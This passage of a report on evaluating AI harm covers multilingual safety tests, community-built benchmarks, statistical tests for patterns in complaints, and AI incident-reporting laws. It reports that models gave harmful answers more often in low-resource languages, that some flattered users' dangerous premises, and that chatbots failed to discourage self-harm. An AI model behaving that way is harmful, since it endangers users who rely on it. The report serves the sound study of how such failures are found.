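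Separate figures for each language solve this problem only if each language has enough prompts. Even a perfect result on 100 prompts proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a share *p* of such prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the probability that n independent test prompts produce no failures falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 100 prompts and no failures, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million requests of the same kind. A developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure in each language to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

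*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, with 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English answers was unsafe, so by the rule of three the English rate could be as high as 4%. In the other languages, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%. Even after subtracting the usual margin of error of about three percentage points, that rate is above 4%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the five languages had between five and eight unsafe answers, which is too small a difference to show which is worst. The translation program and the small model that labelled the answers may also have made mistakes.

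The test took about two hours on one consumer computer. A large developer could afford to run a similar test in 50 languages, although it would need native speakers to check the results.

### The joint test by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, sometimes together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native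 speakers checked. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and people at each institute judged whether the answers were relevant and avoided enabling harm.

On average, the raters accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language came within about 10 to 15% of those in English, a much smaller gap than in the Amharic example. English did not always score highest. On privacy, the best other language scored higher than English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on one type of harm, so a Kenyan clinic choosing between them would learn little from their English scores.

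The institutes ran each language only once for the main results, and most languages had few raters, so small differences between languages mean little. Vij and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a trial of testing methods. They picked languages that staff at the participating institutes spoke fluently, which is sensible if people have to check the answers but leaves out languages whose speakers have no institute in the group. The institutes did not test Burmese, Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya, which are spoken by many of the people whom Facebook's moderation failed.

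### What translated prompts miss

One of the Telugu prompts was a question about whether Ryuichi Kamino, who lives in Yokohama, was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model's answer was nearly incomprehensible and described Kamino as a film star. The question was translated from a dataset developed in Japan, and India, where most Telugu speakers live, took no part in the exercise. The reply shows that the model was bad at Telugu, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would help someone expose a neighbour in Hyderabad.

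Laws also differ between places. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, then judged the answers by Canadian law and with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. A prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test because the copyright had expired in Canada.

Some of the newest research uses prompts adapted to local circumstances instead of plain translations. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that adapted prompts exposed failures in leading open models that plain translations missed. *A Translational Note* cites similar evidence that separate safety filters designed for English became much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages.

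Adaptation is probably only part of the answer. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal numerical representations of prompts. Translated and locally adapted prompts in the same language had very similar representations, and both were only weakly connected to the representations involved in safe behaviour in English. This suggests that changing the language weakens the effect of English safety training even without added local detail. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove the cause.

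### Who grades the answers

Judge models are quick and cheap, but they make more mistakes in some languages than in others. In the joint test, the judge model and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge model passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one Japanese prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The answer explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge model rated this acceptable, but the human rater thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

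A developer relying on such a judge would therefore tend to underestimate harm. It also could not confidently tell a 2% failure rate from a 5% one, because the judge's errors would be larger than the difference.

A model can look safe because it understands a language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared how often six models gave harmful answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101 appeared 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28 out of 1. A model that doesn't understand a dangerous request can hardly give useful help with it. But it will also fail people with ordinary questions, and its apparent safety may disappear once the developer improves its Yoruba, so testers have to score comprehension separately.

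Many tests also check only whether a model refuses. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that these tests miss answers that go along with a user's dangerous premise. For example, a model shouldn't refuse to answer someone who asks how to control diabetes without medication, but a list of diet tips that doesn't mention the risk of going without it could put her in hospital.

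### What developers publish about their current models

Developers report their own tests in *system cards*, technical documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but combines the results for all seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 99.53% of the time with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, and 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, which is how other companies receive the model when they build products on it.

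A pooled failure rate limits how high the rate in any one language can be. If Anthropic used equally many prompts in each of the seven languages, and every failure on the website came from one language, that language's failure rate would be 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. So none of the seven can be very unsafe on the website. The pooled rate without a system prompt, 5.33%, allows much more variation. Six languages with failure rates of 3% and a seventh with 19% would give about the same average.

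Failure rates in real use should be lower than in these tests, because Anthropic tested without the extra safeguards it uses in its products and graded strictly. But people in countries that get little attention may well use the model through a local company's app, where their safety depends partly on that company's system prompt. The seven languages tested include none from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia.

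OpenAI's figures are even harder to break down by language. OpenAI says its safety prompts for GPT-5 "cover multiple languages". For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of all outputs would comply with its harassment policy. If a language accounted for one in 1,000 outputs and 10% of those broke the policy, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall violation rate.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on difficult examples drawn from its users' conversations. It had introduced these tests because models were scoring so well on the older ones that the results no longer revealed much. An August update to the documentation describes tests on prompts OpenAI considers representative of average use. Real conversations are a better guide to what users ask than prompts that staff invent. But few of those conversations will be in languages with few users, and none will come from people who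 gave up on ChatGPT because it worked badly in their language.

Some multilingual results measure something other than safety. OpenAI published general-knowledge exam results in 14 languages for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content under a written policy, but noted that they did not directly assess how well it classifies content. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, warns that readers who see a long list of languages will assume each was tested as thoroughly as English. It found that datasets for languages with fewer resources were worse in most respects.

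### Has the gap narrowed?

The safety gap between languages has probably narrowed for the strongest models. The review of 50 studies cites an early test in which harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones. The 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B is far lower, but the two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the difference does not measure progress. Of the six models tested in Yoruba and Pidgin, Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no gap in Pidgin and was slightly safer in Yoruba than in English, so a large gap is not inevitable even in languages that developers seldom mention.

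However, several models in the same study still had gaps of 12 to 23 percentage points. Most of the models in these studies are also at least a year older than the ones people use in December 2026. For the newest models, outsiders mostly have rates pooled across a few large languages. Anthropic could show how its model does in Hindi, at least, by publishing its existing results by language.

### Samiksha: questions from Indian communities

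People who speak a language can do more than translate somebody else's questions. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that involves the public in decisions about AI, started an evaluation called Samiksha with Microsoft Research India and Karya, which pays people in India for data work. The Collective Intelligence Project complains in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that laboratories in San Francisco, using mostly English data, determine how chatbots respond to everyone else. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which tested answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025.

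The researchers interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health. Four already ran chatbots, and two shared examples of users' questions. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight topics, including maternal health, chronic illness and care for the elderly, and four criteria for a good answer. Karya then recruited 15 native speakers, five for each language. The speakers wrote 810 questions and adapted another 780 from a chatbot's records.

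Translating an English test would be unlikely to produce questions like these. One woman wanted to give birth vaginally after an earlier Caesarean, while everyone around her said it was time for another child. Someone else had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another writer asked what to do when older women in the family advised breastfeeding straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevented it. Standard medical advice is to start within an hour if possible, so a chatbot that assumed the doctors were right and the older women were superstitious would give a bad answer.

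Three models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian model Sarvam-M, generated answers to about half the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, graded the answers, as did GPT-4o and Sarvam-M. The human and model grades broadly agreed in ranking Llama last, but the judge models gave nearly everything high marks. The native speakers marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language that the judge models failed to detect.

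The correlation between the human and machine scores for individual answers was only about 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The two judge models' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at about 0.40, so judge models that agree may share the same blind spots. The correlation with the human scores may be low partly because the judge models scored nearly everything near the maximum, which left little variation to compare.

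The pilot did not test the same models on translated questions, so it cannot show how many more failures the local questions found. It does show that people who know the setting ask different questions and grade more strictly than the machines. The pilot did not mainly test dangerous requests. The graders judged accuracy by their general knowledge, so they could have missed a medical error in a fluent answer. Hamna and colleagues recognise that some answers need expert graders.

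Samiksha has since grown. Karya reports more than 20,000 questions from several fields, and Microsoft counts 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project said from the start that it wanted to work with AI laboratories. The clearest sign of a laboratory's interest is Karya's announcement that it is evaluating chatbots in agriculture and law in partnership with Anthropic, though the announcement does not mention any change to a model. Samiksha's organisers could make its influence easier to judge by publishing which failures they reported to each developer and testing the next version of each model for the same failures.

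### Objections to community-built tests

Hamna and colleagues warn that grading tens of thousands of answers by hand would take too much time and money. The pilot paid 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. At those rates, all 1,590 questions would have cost less than $200, and 100,000 evaluations a little over $20,000, before the cost of training and supervising people. That is a lot for a small charity but very little for a leading AI developer. The researchers' compromise is to let judge models sort the answers and have people check the riskiest ones. Because the judge models often missed mistakes, people should also check a random sample of the answers the models rated highly.

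It is also hard to know who can speak for a community. Several of the organisations warned the researchers, "We cannot speak on behalf of users". They also disagreed with each other. One favoured an answer that reassured a patient even if it was slightly misleading, as long as it also directed her to a clinic, while another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. Partly for this reason, Samiksha had ordinary speakers write and grade the questions, but the 15 writers were not typical of India. All were between 19 and 36, 14 had a university education, and all had worked for Karya before. The researchers plan to recruit more widely.

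The sample questions meant to help the writers influenced what they wrote. After reading one about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites. Another, about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit, led to a question about papaya. The researchers plan to use more general examples next time.

The five organisations were not paid, although they supplied the topics, the standards and some of the data. Hamna and colleagues promise to pay them as the project expands. Payment matters because the organisations that know most about people in difficulty often have the least time for unpaid work, so unpaid projects will tend to attract larger organisations.

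People can be paid to work on a test without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and the national institutes' three joint exercises. They call it "extractive collaboration" when Africans supply labour, data or some of the ideas while outsiders control the computers, the money and most of the decisions. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's institute annotated answers. In a later exercise on AI agents, its staff wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and they are credited as co-authors. The institutes that led the exercises ran the models, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any.

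A shared test needs someone to coordinate it, and running every model in one place makes the results easier to compare. But Kenyan researchers who worry about a new model would want to repeat the test without waiting for organisers in Singapore or London to run another round. They need computing power and access to the model, and nobody should be able to withdraw that access because of an embarrassing result. Samiksha's pilot avoided part of this problem by testing open-weight models.

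Finally, tests become less useful over time. Once questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making the model better at anything else. Local rumours and government health schemes also change, so questions about them become outdated. Organisers can keep some questions secret and write new ones each year, but then they need permanent funding, and outsiders cannot check the secret questions for mistakes.

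### People outside the conversation

Many of Samiksha's sample questions are about someone other than the person asking. One person's brother has tuberculosis, another's father won't give up salty snacks, and a parent thinks their son is addicted to his phone. The graders could judge whether an answer seemed helpful to the person who asked, but the father had no say in the grading. The questions about caring for older people were all written by people aged 36 or younger.

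Testers can check for some harms to outsiders by writing prompts about them, such as the one about the man's hair, but they will miss others if they grade each answer separately. A grader who saw only one of the reports that Doe's stalker wrote with ChatGPT might have taken it for clumsy amateur psychology. The harm came partly from how many reports he wrote and who he sent them to, and the grader would not know either.

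The people an AI system affects often never converse with it. A tenant rejected by screening software never types a prompt, so a safety test in her language would not reveal the mistake. Testers could give the software pairs of applications that differ only in a name or postcode and see whether its recommendation changes. To learn how often it rejects good tenants, they would need the agency's records and independent evidence of who pays the rent, much as checking the Kenyan insurance model requires measured incomes. The agency holds the records but has no evidence of whether the people it turned away would have paid.

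## Aggregated individual reporting: finding a pattern in single complaints

A tenant turned down by screening software cannot tell from her own case whether the software treats people like her worse than others. If several hundred rejected tenants reported their cases to the same place, someone could compare them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this comparison. A companion paper by Dai and three co-authors, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describes a process in which people affected by a named system report bad experiences with it, an administrator tests the reports together, and certain results lead to action. Because all the reports concern one system, the administrator can compare the people who report with everyone the system affects.

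### What the test compares

Reports arrive one at a time. Each includes some facts about the person, such as age, sex or postcode, and the administrator uses these to define groups in advance. Groups may overlap, so a woman of 62 can count as a woman, as someone over 60 and as a woman over 60. For each group G, the test uses two shares:

- μ₀(G) is the group's share of the *reference population*, meaning everyone who could have been harmed, such as all applicants for a loan. The administrator has to know this figure.
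- μ(G) is the group's long-run share of reports, which the administrator learns about as reports come in.

The administrator also chooses a number β (beta), which sets how overrepresented a group must be before it matters. The *null hypothesis*, the uninteresting explanation that the test tries to rule out, is

μ(G) ≤ β × μ₀(G).

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 1.2, the null hypothesis is that the group supplies at most 12% of reports. The test flags the group when the reports make this very unlikely. The administrator also sets α (alpha), the highest acceptable probability of ever flagging a group for which the null hypothesis is true. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.1.

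The test only compares groups with each other. If a system harmed everyone equally and everyone were equally likely to report it, no group would be overrepresented, however much harm the system did.

### Why an ordinary test fails

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance and looks once. An administrator who receives reports every day will want to look much more often, since waiting leaves people exposed to harm. But each additional look raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

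*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a trial with pupils in which the treatment had no effect. An analyst who checked an ordinary 5% test up to 100 times, and stopped at the first significant result, raised a false alarm in 37.6% of the simulations. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the probability of a false alarm reaches 100% if the analyst can collect data forever. Outsiders can rarely detect the problem afterwards because, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), published results seldom include how often the analyst looked.

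### A test that works like a bet

The method that worked best overall for Dai and colleagues treats each report as a bet against the null hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each group. Each new report multiplies that money by

1 + λ × (x − β × μ₀(G)),

where x is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 if not. The stake, λ (lambda), lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm sets it before each report according to how earlier bets turned out.

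For the group with 10% of the population, with β at 1.2 and the stake fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a report from a member multiplies the money by 1.44 and any other report multiplies it by 0.94. If members supply exactly 12% of reports, the average multiplier is

0.12 × 1.44 + 0.88 × 0.94 = 1,

so the gambler can expect no gain. If they supply less, she can expect a loss. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the probability of *ever* multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. The administrator can therefore check after every report and flag the group once the gambler has made ten times her money. In the simulated trial with pupils, three tests of this kind raised false alarms in only about 2% of cases. In return, they usually need more data than a single ordinary test.

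The more groups are tested, the more likely it is that one will look overrepresented by chance. Dai and colleagues use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the gambler has to reach 290 instead of 10. This takes far less than 29 times as many reports, because her money compounds. Suppose the system harms the group at twice the rate of everyone else, and all harmed people are equally likely to report. The group then supplies 18% of reports, and her money grows by about 1.6% per report. It typically reaches 10 after 150 reports, 290 after 360, and 1,150, the threshold for 115 groups, after 450.

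Harm to smaller groups takes longer to detect. If a group made up 1% of the population and had the same excess harm, detecting it would take about 2,800 reports from the whole population. Blatant discrimination shows up much faster. If every report came from the group with 10% of the population, 16 would be enough.

Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler test, which counts each group's reports and allows a margin for chance. In the same example, the count would have to reach 194 of the first 1,000 reports, above the 120 that the null hypothesis permits. A version with a narrower margin gives faster results, but its limit on false alarms holds only approximately.

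### Vaccine side effects

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. In early 2021, doctors described cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. Dai and colleagues asked how soon their tests would have detected this.

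They took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, in order of arrival, and compared the reports from each of 29 age and sex groups with that group's share of vaccinated people. They set β at 2 or higher, assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. The table gives the number of reports, across all groups, that arrived before the tests flagged each of two groups in 2021.

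| Test | β | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 2 | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Betting | 3 | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) |
| Counting | 2 | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Counting | 3 | 111 (20 April) | 612 (6 June) |

The younger group probably came later because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times to check that the result did not depend on a lucky order. In about 80 of the shuffles, the betting test with β at 2 flagged a group within the first 100 reports.

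The March date makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the test searched only for myocarditis, which somebody would already have had to suspect. The reference shares were also approximate. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so Dai and colleagues multiplied the age share by the sex share.

Vaccine reporting also has an advantage that AI reporting lacks. A young man with chest pain goes to a hospital, where a doctor diagnoses him. Health professionals must report certain side effects. A rejected loan applicant has nobody to work out what caused the refusal and report it for her.

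### Mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues then used data on American mortgage applications from 2019, in which the news organisation The Markup had found racial disparities even among applicants with similar finances. They selected about 183,000 applicants for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused her even though her debts were low relative to her income.

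These applicants had not filed reports, so the researchers simulated who would. In the first version, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances reported, falling to 10% of those with the worst finances. In the second, everyone refused a loan reported it. The third reversed the first pattern, so many reports came from people the study did not count as harmed. Each cell below shows the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, followed by that group's *relative risk*, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all applicants.

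| β | Healthy finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Healthy finances report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638; 1.70 | 519; 1.65 | 403; 1.65 |
| 1.8 | 16,425; 1.98 | 9,977; 1.89 | 4,629; 1.76 |

The test found groups with much more harm than average, though Dai and colleagues do not name them. Raising β made the test far slower. The quick version of the counting test could flag groups with little extra harm. When β was 1.6 and the least suitable people reported most, it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups' relative risk averaged only 1.05.

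The simulated applicants were unusually willing to report. At the 4.8% complaint rate of the American fraud victims described earlier, it would take about 13,000 harmed people to produce 638 genuine reports. Reporting rates in the simulations varied only with applicants' finances, so the simulations did not test what happens when a group stays silent because of language barriers, fear or ignorance of the system.

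### The assumption about who reports

By Bayes' rule, a group's overrepresentation among reports is the product of two things:

μ(G) ÷ μ₀(G) = relative risk × relative reporting.

*Relative reporting* is the number of reports per harm in the group, divided by the same figure for the whole population. The administrator observes only the product of relative risk and relative reporting. To infer risk, Dai and colleagues assume that no group's relative reporting exceeds some limit, b. A flagged group's relative risk is then at least β/b. If β is 1.75 and no group's reports per harm are more than 25% above the population average, members of a flagged group suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person.

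Because this assumption sets an upper limit but no lower one, it keeps the administrator from mistaking a group that reports more readily for one that is harmed more, but a group that the test does not flag may still be suffering more harm. The next table shows what happens in the earlier example, where a group makes up 10% of the population and suffers harm at twice the rate of everyone else, as its members become less likely to report.

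| Reports per harm, compared with everyone else | Group's share of reports | Flagged with β at 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18.2% | Yes, after about 360 reports |
| 56% | 11.1% | No |
| One-tenth | 2.2% | No |
| One-fiftieth | 0.4% | No |

The last row uses the fiftyfold gap from the invented example of two groups at the start, but a much smaller gap is enough for the test to miss a group. In this example, the test misses the group once its reporting falls below about 61% of everyone else's. The 56% reflects the 44% shortfall in fraud complaints from heavily Black areas of the United States, quoted by Consumer Action. Waiting for more data does not help. When the group reports at one-fiftieth of everyone else's rate, the gambler loses about 6% of her money with each further report.

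When some groups underreport, others can also look disproportionately harmed. Suppose a system harms everyone at the same rate, but half the population reports at one-fiftieth of the other half's rate. A group that makes up 10% of the population and belongs to the half that reports more will supply almost 20% of reports. The test will flag that group, and the administrator may spend money helping people who are no worse off than those who rarely report.

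### Estimating how much goes unreported

If the administrator knew that a group reported at one-fiftieth of the usual rate, each report from the group could count as 50. But out of 1,000 reports, only about four would come from the group, and the number could easily be one or nine by chance. The group's corrected share of reports could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 31%. The correction also depends heavily on the estimated reporting rate. If the group actually reported at one twenty-fifth of the usual rate, the same four reports would be consistent with the group suffering no more harm than anyone else.

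Researchers who study city complaint lines have found ways to estimate reporting rates. Liu and colleagues counted repeat reports of the same problem, a method that could work for AI faults that many people meet independently, such as a chatbot that keeps repeating a false claim about a politician. They warn that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. It may therefore be hard to apply to refused loans, which are also private.

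Agostini, Pierson and Garg instead used reports from neighbouring areas to infer where floods had gone unreported. If every district around yours reports flooding after a storm, yours has probably flooded too, even if nobody there has reported it. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, they divided New York into 2,221 small areas and gave each a hidden state, flooded or dry. They assumed that neighbouring areas were likely to share a state, and that a flooded area's chance of reporting could depend on factors such as its population, income and racial composition. They then fitted the model to find the floods and reporting rates that best explained the reports.

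They fitted the model to data from roughly the first four hours after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 areas had reported flooding, and used it to predict which other areas would report flooding over the following days. Given one area that later reported flooding and one that did not, the model ranked the area that reported higher 68% of the time. Simpler methods that ignored under-reporting did so 63% to 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

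That is a modest gain, and later reports are an imperfect check because they have the same bias as early ones. A version of the model that assumed the same reporting rate in every area predicted the later reports just as well. But the version that let rates differ would have sent more inspections to areas with non-white and less educated residents, bringing those residents' share of inspections closer to their share of the population. Nobody could check which version was right, because there was no list of the actual floods.

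The method assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. It also works only if harm spreads in a way the analyst understands. For a lending algorithm, the analyst could treat applicants with similar incomes and debts as neighbours. But a discriminatory algorithm treats some people worse than others with similar finances, so the neighbours of a silent group may be the applicants the algorithm treats well.

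### Asking people who did not complain

Checking a sample of people or places, whether or not anyone has complained, avoids much of this guesswork. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million complaints to New York City's hotline with about a million inspections covering streets, parks, rats, food and consumer businesses. They removed inspections that followed a complaint, because these would have repeated the bias in the complaints.

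Predictions based on complaints alone correlated only weakly with later inspection results (0.10). Adding inspection data to the model's training raised the correlation to 0.53. Complaints improved predictions most when inspections were scarce and complaints were a fair guide to the problem, as they were for rats. For problems that the city never inspected, the model had to use the average reporting pattern from the other problems.

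The administrator could interview a random sample of the people an AI system has scored. If the system harms 10% of one group and 5% of everyone else, interviews with about 500 people from each should make the difference clear. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the survey would need about 27,000 people from each, so surveys suit common harms much better than rare ones. People also cannot describe a harm they have not noticed, so interviewers may need the system's records or independent measurements, such as the household consumption surveys suggested for Kenya.

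Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too diffuse or private for individual reports. They roughly estimated that in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 4 million conversations with American users seeking support. The estimate relies partly on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. After removing duplicates and general stories, they found three individual cases from that year in a large incident database. Even if the estimate is far off, the gap between the two figures would still be enormous.

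### Paid intermediaries, telephone lines and visits

The administrator could also try to get more people to report. A legal-aid office or a community health worker could explain what the system does and help people recognise a suspicious decision and report it. They should be paid for this, like the organisations that help to build local safety tests.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes a comparable project, FairFare, which collects data from ride-hailing drivers to show how much they earn. Its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. In another project, the Mozilla Foundation recruited volunteers to report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that people who did not speak English fared worst. Both projects reached people an ordinary complaints desk would probably have missed.

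Intermediaries change who reports, however, and the test cannot distinguish a higher reporting rate from greater harm. If a well-funded charity doubled the reporting rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population and suffers no excess harm, that group would supply 18% of reports, the same share as a group of that size that suffers twice as much harm. The administrator should therefore record how each report arrived and compare groups within each route. Having several organisations in each region would also help, because a single organisation might not pass on complaints from a neighbouring ethnic group it dislikes.

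People who cannot read the form, or have no internet connection, could report by telephone or in person. New York's city line already takes calls and text messages. For a system used in several countries, the administrator would need staff who speak the relevant languages, because automatic transcription tends to be least accurate in languages with little training data. Staff would also have to ask callers for the details that define the groups, such as age and address. Some people will not want to give these to a stranger, especially if they fear the agency they are complaining about.

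A telephone line mainly removes obstacles at the end of the process. Like the translated form in the opening example, it does little for people who do not know that a system was involved. Deployers could help those people by naming the system in every decision letter and printing the telephone number beside it.

### False and machine-written reports

The test limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by fake reports. Suppose a group suffers no extra harm and sends 100 of 1,000 honest reports. About 98 fake reports in its name would raise its share to 18%. Someone who wanted to protect the system could instead lower a harmed group's share by sending fake reports in other groups' names. If a group with twice the harm sent 182 of 1,000 reports, about 515 of these fakes would push its share below 12%. Getting a group flagged would take even fewer fakes if they came in a burst.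 In the earlier example, 16 at the very start would be enough, because the test reacts quickly to a one-sided run of reports.

A language model can write hundreds of fake complaints in different styles within minutes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* acknowledges that attempts to manipulate the system are a serious concern and cites "review bombing", in which crowds flood a product's page with hostile reviews. The false complaints against government critics in Vietnam show that people will make similar efforts for political reasons.

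Filtering out text that looks machine-written would be a poor defence against fake reports. Someone who speaks little English may ask a chatbot to write down what happened to her, which doesn't make her report less true. Fakes can also be written by hand. Checking whether the person had any dealings with the system would work better. A lender could print a single-use code on each decision letter, which would prove that the report came from a real applicant without requiring her name. Codes would not work for people who never receive a decision, such as the women in Grok's pictures.

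The administrator could also investigate a random sample of reports in depth to estimate how many are false in each group. Raising β to allow for false reports is simpler, but it can greatly lengthen the wait for a flag. In the mortgage simulation, raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the wait from 638 reports to more than 16,000. Any demand for proof will also discourage some honest people, probably those with the fewest documents. A more lenient reporting process is easier to defend if a flag only starts an investigation of the flagged system's records and does not by itself lead to a penalty.

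### Who would run it, and who would have to answer

A developer has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also define the groups narrowly or withhold embarrassing results. A deployer can often hear more easily from the people affected. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* describes a hospital system that collected doctors' and nurses' comments on software that writes up medical appointments. The comments exposed mistakes that could endanger patients, which the hospital could raise with the software company. But deployers may not want to hear about some harms. For example, a landlord who likes his screening software has little reason to advertise a complaints line to the applicants it rejects.

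An independent organisation has less of a conflict of interest, but it cannot change the system and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether drivers had been underpaid, no longer exists. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings without disclosing whether it had changed its algorithm.

The choice of administrator also affects who reports. In a study of millions of American consumer complaints, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, received far more complaints from Black and college-educated areas than the Federal Trade Commission or the Better Business Bureaus. One database for each AI system would still be better than several competing ones. *FLARE-AI* lists 15 places that take reports of AI flaws or incidents. If 360 reports about one system were spread evenly over four of them, each would have 90, probably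 too few to flag anyone.

The CFPB's complaint system is a partial model for a duty to answer, because it forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. However, *Aggregated Individual Reporting* reports no known enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found worrying ones. In the vaccine system, by contrast, officials watch for patterns and may investigate a side effect or warn the public, but the system is not designed to settle an individual patient's grievance.

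People harmed by AI need both a remedy in their own case and a response to the wider pattern. A woman refused a flat wants somebody to reconsider her application, whether or not anyone else has complained. If enough others do complain, the software's developer should have to explain the pattern and publish what it changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists some of the decisions that designers of a reporting system must make, including which events count, who must report them, who else may report them, and who receives the information. An outside administrator would also need to know how many people in each group the system has scored. Dai and colleagues had those numbers for mortgages because American lenders must disclose data on applications, but most companies that score tenants or job applicants publish nothing comparable.

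## Incident-reporting and complaint laws: who may report AI harm

Governments could require companies to publish such figures, but recent AI laws mostly require only that developers report serious incidents to a public authority. Other provisions let affected people complain, usually with weaker guarantees. The table covers the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models. A *market surveillance authority* is a national agency that checks whether products meet EU rules.

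| Rule | Who must report | Who may report or ask | To whom | By when | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | Developers of high-risk systems | – | Market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | The authority must act within 7 days but owes the injured person no reply |
| AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | – | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to reply to the injured person |
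| AI Act, Article 85: complaints | Nobody | Any person or organisation | Market surveillance authority | No deadline | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanations | Nobody | A person significantly affected by a decision | The deployer | No deadline | The deployer must explain |
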